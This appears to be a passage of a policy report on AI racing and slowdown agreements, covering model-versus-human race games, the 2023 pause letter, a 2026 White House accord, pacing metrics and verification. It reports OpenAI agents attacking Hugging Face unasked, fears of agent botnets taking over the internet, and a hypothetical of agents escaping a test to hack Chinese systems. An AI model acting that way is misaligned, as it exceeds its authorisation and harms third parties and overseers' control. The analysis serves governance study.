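| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A researcher who used only GPT-5-nano would conclude that racers are mostly careful, while one who used only Gemini would conclude the opposite. GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but a model can match the average without matching the range of human play. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the players' first five rounds by pattern of play. People showed all 11 of the common patterns it found, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, both of which began with a safe move by each side.

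Variety among players matters because one reckless competitor can put pressure on everyone else. Suppose one person in five always races. A group of five people chosen at random then has a 67 percent chance of including at least one racer, while five copies of a careful model would include none. A simulation that uses copies of one model could therefore leave out the kind of player who starts a race.

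The models also responded to different things than people did. The best predictor of a person's next move was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

Even a single model's response to falling behind could change with the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's chief as fond of big gambles, these figures became 50 and 63 percent. A researcher could therefore find that falling behind makes a developer more reckless or less so, depending on a short description of its chief.

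A model may also fail to understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. It still produced moves that looked reasonable. When the researchers presented the same game through different stories, the model's share of Unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. The seven models in the table are different and may understand the game much better, but researchers need to check this before they treat a model's moves as strategy.

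For now, language models are more useful for finding possible weaknesses in an exercise than for predicting what people would do. Their behaviour matters more directly if they advise the people who make these decisions. Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring this use. A model that recommends restraint in a routine test might recommend escalation when its user describes the same situation but adds a deadline.

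### How to test whether racing reduces safety

A better experiment would vary only how close the nearest rival is. Every group would play a company with the same technology, budget and story, but a rival would be almost as advanced in only half the games. If racing makes developers less careful, the companies with a close rival should spend less on safety and deploy sooner.

The researchers would have to assign groups to the two versions at random. Otherwise, AI safety researchers might mostly play one version and business students the other, and nobody could tell whether the players or the rival had caused the difference. Players should get their roles at random too. The researchers should also register their main prediction before the first game, as Fernández Domingos and Han did.

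Before any dice roll, each team would write down how much of its capacity goes to safety and whether it will wait. Teams should be able to wait weeks or months as well as a whole turn, so that the game can represent delays like those of 2026. They would also write down how dangerous they think their system is and how close they think the rival is. These estimates would show whether a team took a risk knowingly or misjudged it. The researchers would compare the teams' choices rather than the games' outcomes, which also depend on luck.

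People who did not design the game should decide whether actions succeed, using odds the researchers set in advance. Other judges could rate how careful each decision was, using a record that omits every mention of the rival. At least two judges should rate each decision separately, to show how much the ratings depend on the judge.

Organisers could run these games under different rules. Some games could include accidents during training, so that neglecting safety can hurt a team before the final roll. Organisers could also vary whether teams know which turn is the last, and whether a disaster costs every player their prize money or only the team responsible. This last change would test the shared-risk externality, which the two-player laboratory race left out. If players with a close rival cut safety under all these rules, the designers' assumptions probably don't explain the result. If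 they cut it under only one rule, researchers would know which assumption to examine.

Such a test would need more games than researchers could easily run. Suppose 50 percent of teams without a close rival choose to wait, compared with 20 percent of teams with a close rival. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 39 games of each version, or 78 in all. That is nearly twice as many as the designers of Intelligence Rising ran in four years. If 35 percent of teams with a close rival waited, instead of 20 percent, researchers would need about 340 games in all.

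Decision games are a more practical way to reach these numbers, because they are short and, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, work online with little loss in data quality. Researchers could use long exercises to find the decisions that matter most, then test each one in a short game with hundreds of groups. Language models could play the game first to help designers find confusing instructions or any single rule that determines the result.

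Even a well-run experiment might not show how a chief executive or a president would behave. Researchers could test this by having people act out a decision that a real company is about to make, such as whether to release a model after a worrying test. They would record the players' choices before the company announced its own. After enough decisions, they could check whether the players' choices matched the companies' more often than forecasts by people who had only read about the situation. If they didn't, there would be little reason to trust such exercises to predict behavior in a race that hasn't happened yet.

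## Can companies and governments agree to slow down?

Several of the models in earlier sections contain a range of danger in which every developer would prefer joint restraint to a race, but each will race if it expects the others to. An agreement could get them out of this position if it had four parts:

1. The parties share a view of the danger, so each thinks that slowing down is worth the cost.
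2. They set a limit that they can measure.
3. They can verify that the others are keeping to it.
4. Anyone who defects faces a penalty larger than the gain.

Good verification can make up for a weak penalty. Suppose a company would gain 10 by secretly breaking the limit. If its rivals have a 50 percent chance of finding out, only a penalty above 20 will deter it. If they have a 90 percent chance, a penalty of just over 11 is enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the penalty is that the other firm starts racing again, so no court is needed.

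### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk.

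No leading lab agreed to the pause, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. All four parts of an agreement were missing. Developers disagreed about whether the models of the time were dangerous. OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not have known whether its own next model would exceed the limit. No inspector had access to anyone's training runs, and a lab that carried on would have faced no penalty.

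Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about technical research, but a pause could also have given governments time to prepare the inspections and legal powers that a later slowdown would need.

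The American government got voluntary promises instead. In July 2023 seven companies told the White House that they would test their models before release. That September Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of nine closed-door forums on AI legislation. Three years later Congress was still at an impasse. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Speaker of the House said the conclusions of an earlier congressional task force had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology.

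### Amodei's three steps

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

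1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of employees.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

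The first step is mostly verification. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, so they could notice a company speeding up long before it released anything. But evaluators can't enforce a limit on the pace of development until someone sets one, and Amodei committed Anthropic only to this first step.

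Other company leaders endorsed the essay within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right", that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. These statements are much closer to a shared view of the danger than anything in 2023. But endorsements are easy to give (Musk had also signed the 2023 letter), and the four men had not agreed on what "slow" meant.

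David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was either an election-season stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This test is too strict, because in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. As an earlier section describes, OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down on their own, but only for weeks.

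Trump objected to new rules. His administration did not want to lose its edge over China, and he vowed not to "stifle" AI (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to Duball, he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. He expected people to use the models for good and federal agencies to catch those who didn't. This approach addresses misuse but not loss of control, where the agencies would have no criminal to catch.

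### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly the whole text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

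1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
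4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text ends with a statement that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that the companies will carry them out regardless. The clause about hacking followed a series of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

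The accord is weak on all four parts of an agreement to slow down. Its signatories accept that AI needs controls but declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This leaves out the shared-risk externality, which is why a company's own interest in safety is not enough. The accord sets no limit on speed. Each company finds its own auditor and need not publish the results, so rivals may never learn whether it is complying. New York's garages show what can happen when the tester's customer is also the one being tested. The accord also has no penalty for breaking it, and Trump described it as "morally binding".

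Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. In his model, labs hurry because arriving early improves their odds of winning the prize, and the accord does not change that incentive. Turning the four layers into law would still let each lab choose its own speed. A voluntary pledge on speed would also fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it. The audits might lower the risk by making labs do more safety work, although in the model the labs then speed up, which cancels part of the benefit.

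Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits and board committees work. A committee that stopped a dangerous training run would reduce both speed and danger, so the accord could do more than the model accounts for. But the committee would have to act against the company's commercial interest, and nobody outside the company could force it to.

People's opinions of the accord depended on what they wanted to happen next. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that left some questions unanswered. Amodei and Zuckerberg described it as a start. Basu reports that Sacks treated the job as done.

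### What should a limit measure?

An agreement to slow down needs a measure that every developer can use. One candidate is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its next model went past a set score.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigns to each word that actually comes next. (Real models use pieces of words.) If these probabilities are $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, then

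$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A model that gives every correct word a 10 percent chance has a perplexity of 10, which means it is as uncertain as a random choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Labs could agree on a perplexity threshold before anyone reached it, because perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives a single number for any language model.

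But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing a program can make a model far more useful, and more dangerous, without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity could therefore push labs to do more of this training.

Gaming the measure could be simple. A lab could adjust its model to spread probability over more words, so that each correct word gets a 5 percent chance instead of 10 percent. The model's perplexity would double from 10 to 20, making it look much less capable even if its first guess never changed. Testers would need to examine the model before any such adjustment.

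The most common alternative is to limit computing power, because training a large model takes a lot of it. But a fixed limit would become looser over time. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same result to a third each year, after two years developers could stay within the limit and build a model that would once have required nine times the limit.

A government could also limit how much risk each company takes. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is and the government sets a maximum. In the group's example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. This estimated reduction is a judgement, and assessors would struggle to apply the limit fairly if they disagreed about loss of control as much as developers do.

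In his November essay, Amodei calls for legislation that would make companies assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also control the pace of frontier development and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. One way to limit that speed is to make companies wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The AI Futures Project's estimates, described earlier, cover Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

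A waiting period has the most effect when progress is fastest. If a company takes 300 days to build each generation of models, a 60-day wait makes each generation take a fifth longer. If AI cuts the building time to 20 days, the same wait makes each generation take 80 days, four times as long. If the company needs each generation to build the next, it could then complete fewer than five a year, compared with 18 without the rule.

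| What the rule limits | How a developer might get round it | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| How well a model predicts text | Use more reinforcement learning, or make the model look worse on the test | The unadjusted model, and texts it has never seen |
| Computing power used in training | Use better algorithms | Records from data centres |
| Estimated risk | Choose sympathetic assessors | Wide access, and an agreed way to estimate risk |
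| Time before a new model can do AI research | Describe a new model as an update to an old one | Logs of which models do the company's research |

### Is it legal?

Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies agreed to delay releasing better models, a court might see this as a conspiracy to deprive customers of them.

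Good intentions would not necessarily protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful and said exceptions were up to Congress. The German carmakers' agreement on small fluid tanks, described earlier, shows why authorities don't automatically trust competitors who set technical standards together.

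Some kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that qualifying joint research and standard-setting are judged under the "rule of reason", which means a court weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. He thinks the law could distinguish pacing and safety standards from agreements on prices or output. Labs that did less capability research would also have more chips free to serve customers, but his model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that customers would gain. He also reports a warning that even the regular meetings in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

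Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before it works on safety. This is true of anything a company can do alone, such as testing its models or giving evaluators access to them. But a joint limit on speed works only if competitors restrain themselves together. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey the same law have not conspired. Antitrust law is therefore mainly an obstacle to private agreements, which is a good argument for legislation.

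### How could anyone check?

Verification could start with the most advanced chips. Only a few companies can make them, so governments could keep a register of who buys them and inspect the data centres that house them. However, a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers are obeying limits on training. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would later give inspectors the data and the steps of every large training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the recorded model. They would need to check only a random sample of chips. If one chip in a hundred had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including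 at least one of them.

This works only for chips that inspectors know about and that can keep such records. Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder, because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use by customers. Inspectors might also learn trade secrets, or military secrets if the agreement is between states.

Embedded evaluators could answer many of these questions by reading a company's plans and logs. A waiting period would depend almost entirely on them, since only an insider could see which model was doing the research. But the United States and China are unlikely to let each other's evaluators work inside their best laboratories, so an agreement between them would have to rely more on monitoring chips and data centres.

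Labs are still tempted to cheat even when compliance is widespread. Gan points out that when every lab slows down equally, their relative positions stay the same, so a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its odds of winning. Verification therefore has to continue for as long as the agreement lasts.

### An agreement with China

In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese systems, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. This would work only if Washington were willing to admit the failure and Beijing believed the explanation.

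The hotline may help the two governments develop a shared view of the danger, but it places no limits on either of them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and took nine more years to agree to limit their long-range missiles.

According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress, and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

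The easiest agreement to sign may not be the easiest to verify. Compliance with a ban on AI-made biological weapons could be as hard to check as compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A limit on how fast a laboratory's AI may improve itself would also be hard to check, because the satellites that counted missile silos can't measure that speed.

China's proposals have mainly concerned who writes the rules for AI and who has access to it. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and his government published an action plan that covered safety standards, open sharing and help for developing countries. None of these proposals would limit how fast anyone develops AI. Berkowitz wrote in September 2026 that nobody in China was having the kind of "we'd-better-stop moment"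 that American companies were having.

An agreement is still possible. If the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence, as much of the evidence in an earlier section suggests, it would give up little by accepting a limit on self-improving AI. But it may suspect that the United States wants to freeze its own lead, as the Soviet Union suspected of the Baruch Plan. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while negotiating, which protects the American lead but also gives China a reason to suspect this.

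### Who gains from a slowdown?

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals who don't join would catch up. Amodei accepts this and writes that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states. If that lead is nine months and American companies slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead will be gone in 18 months.

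That calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their speed without help. Some of their progress comes from distilling American models and building on published American research, so they may slow down too if American companies do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in the best model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter as well. If losing the lead is less dangerous, a country can give up more of it for safety.

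Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and no agreement can recall the copies. A limit on the leading labs would give them time to work on preventing loss of control of the most advanced systems, but it would do little about misuse once an open-weight model reached the same level. The limit would have to cover open-weight developers too, or end when they caught up.

Others fear the opposite, that a slowdown would entrench the leading companies. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked for limits on the race. A limit that applied only at the frontier should shrink the leaders' advantage, because everyone behind them could continue at full speed. But the costs of audits, evaluators and lawyers favor the leaders, since a small company has less revenue to pay for them. A law could reduce this problem by exempting developers well behind the frontier.

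Critics also object to letting the industry police itself. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors, on whom Amodei models his embedded evaluators, have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that relying on voluntary commitments could lead to a decade of promises with "no enforceable accountability". Anthropic's experience supports their objection, since it dropped its promise to pause when it expected rivals not to pause.

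The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can start on them now. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, while Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. With opinion so divided, Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. That commission took about 20 months to report, which is longer than the 18-month race in Gan's scenario.
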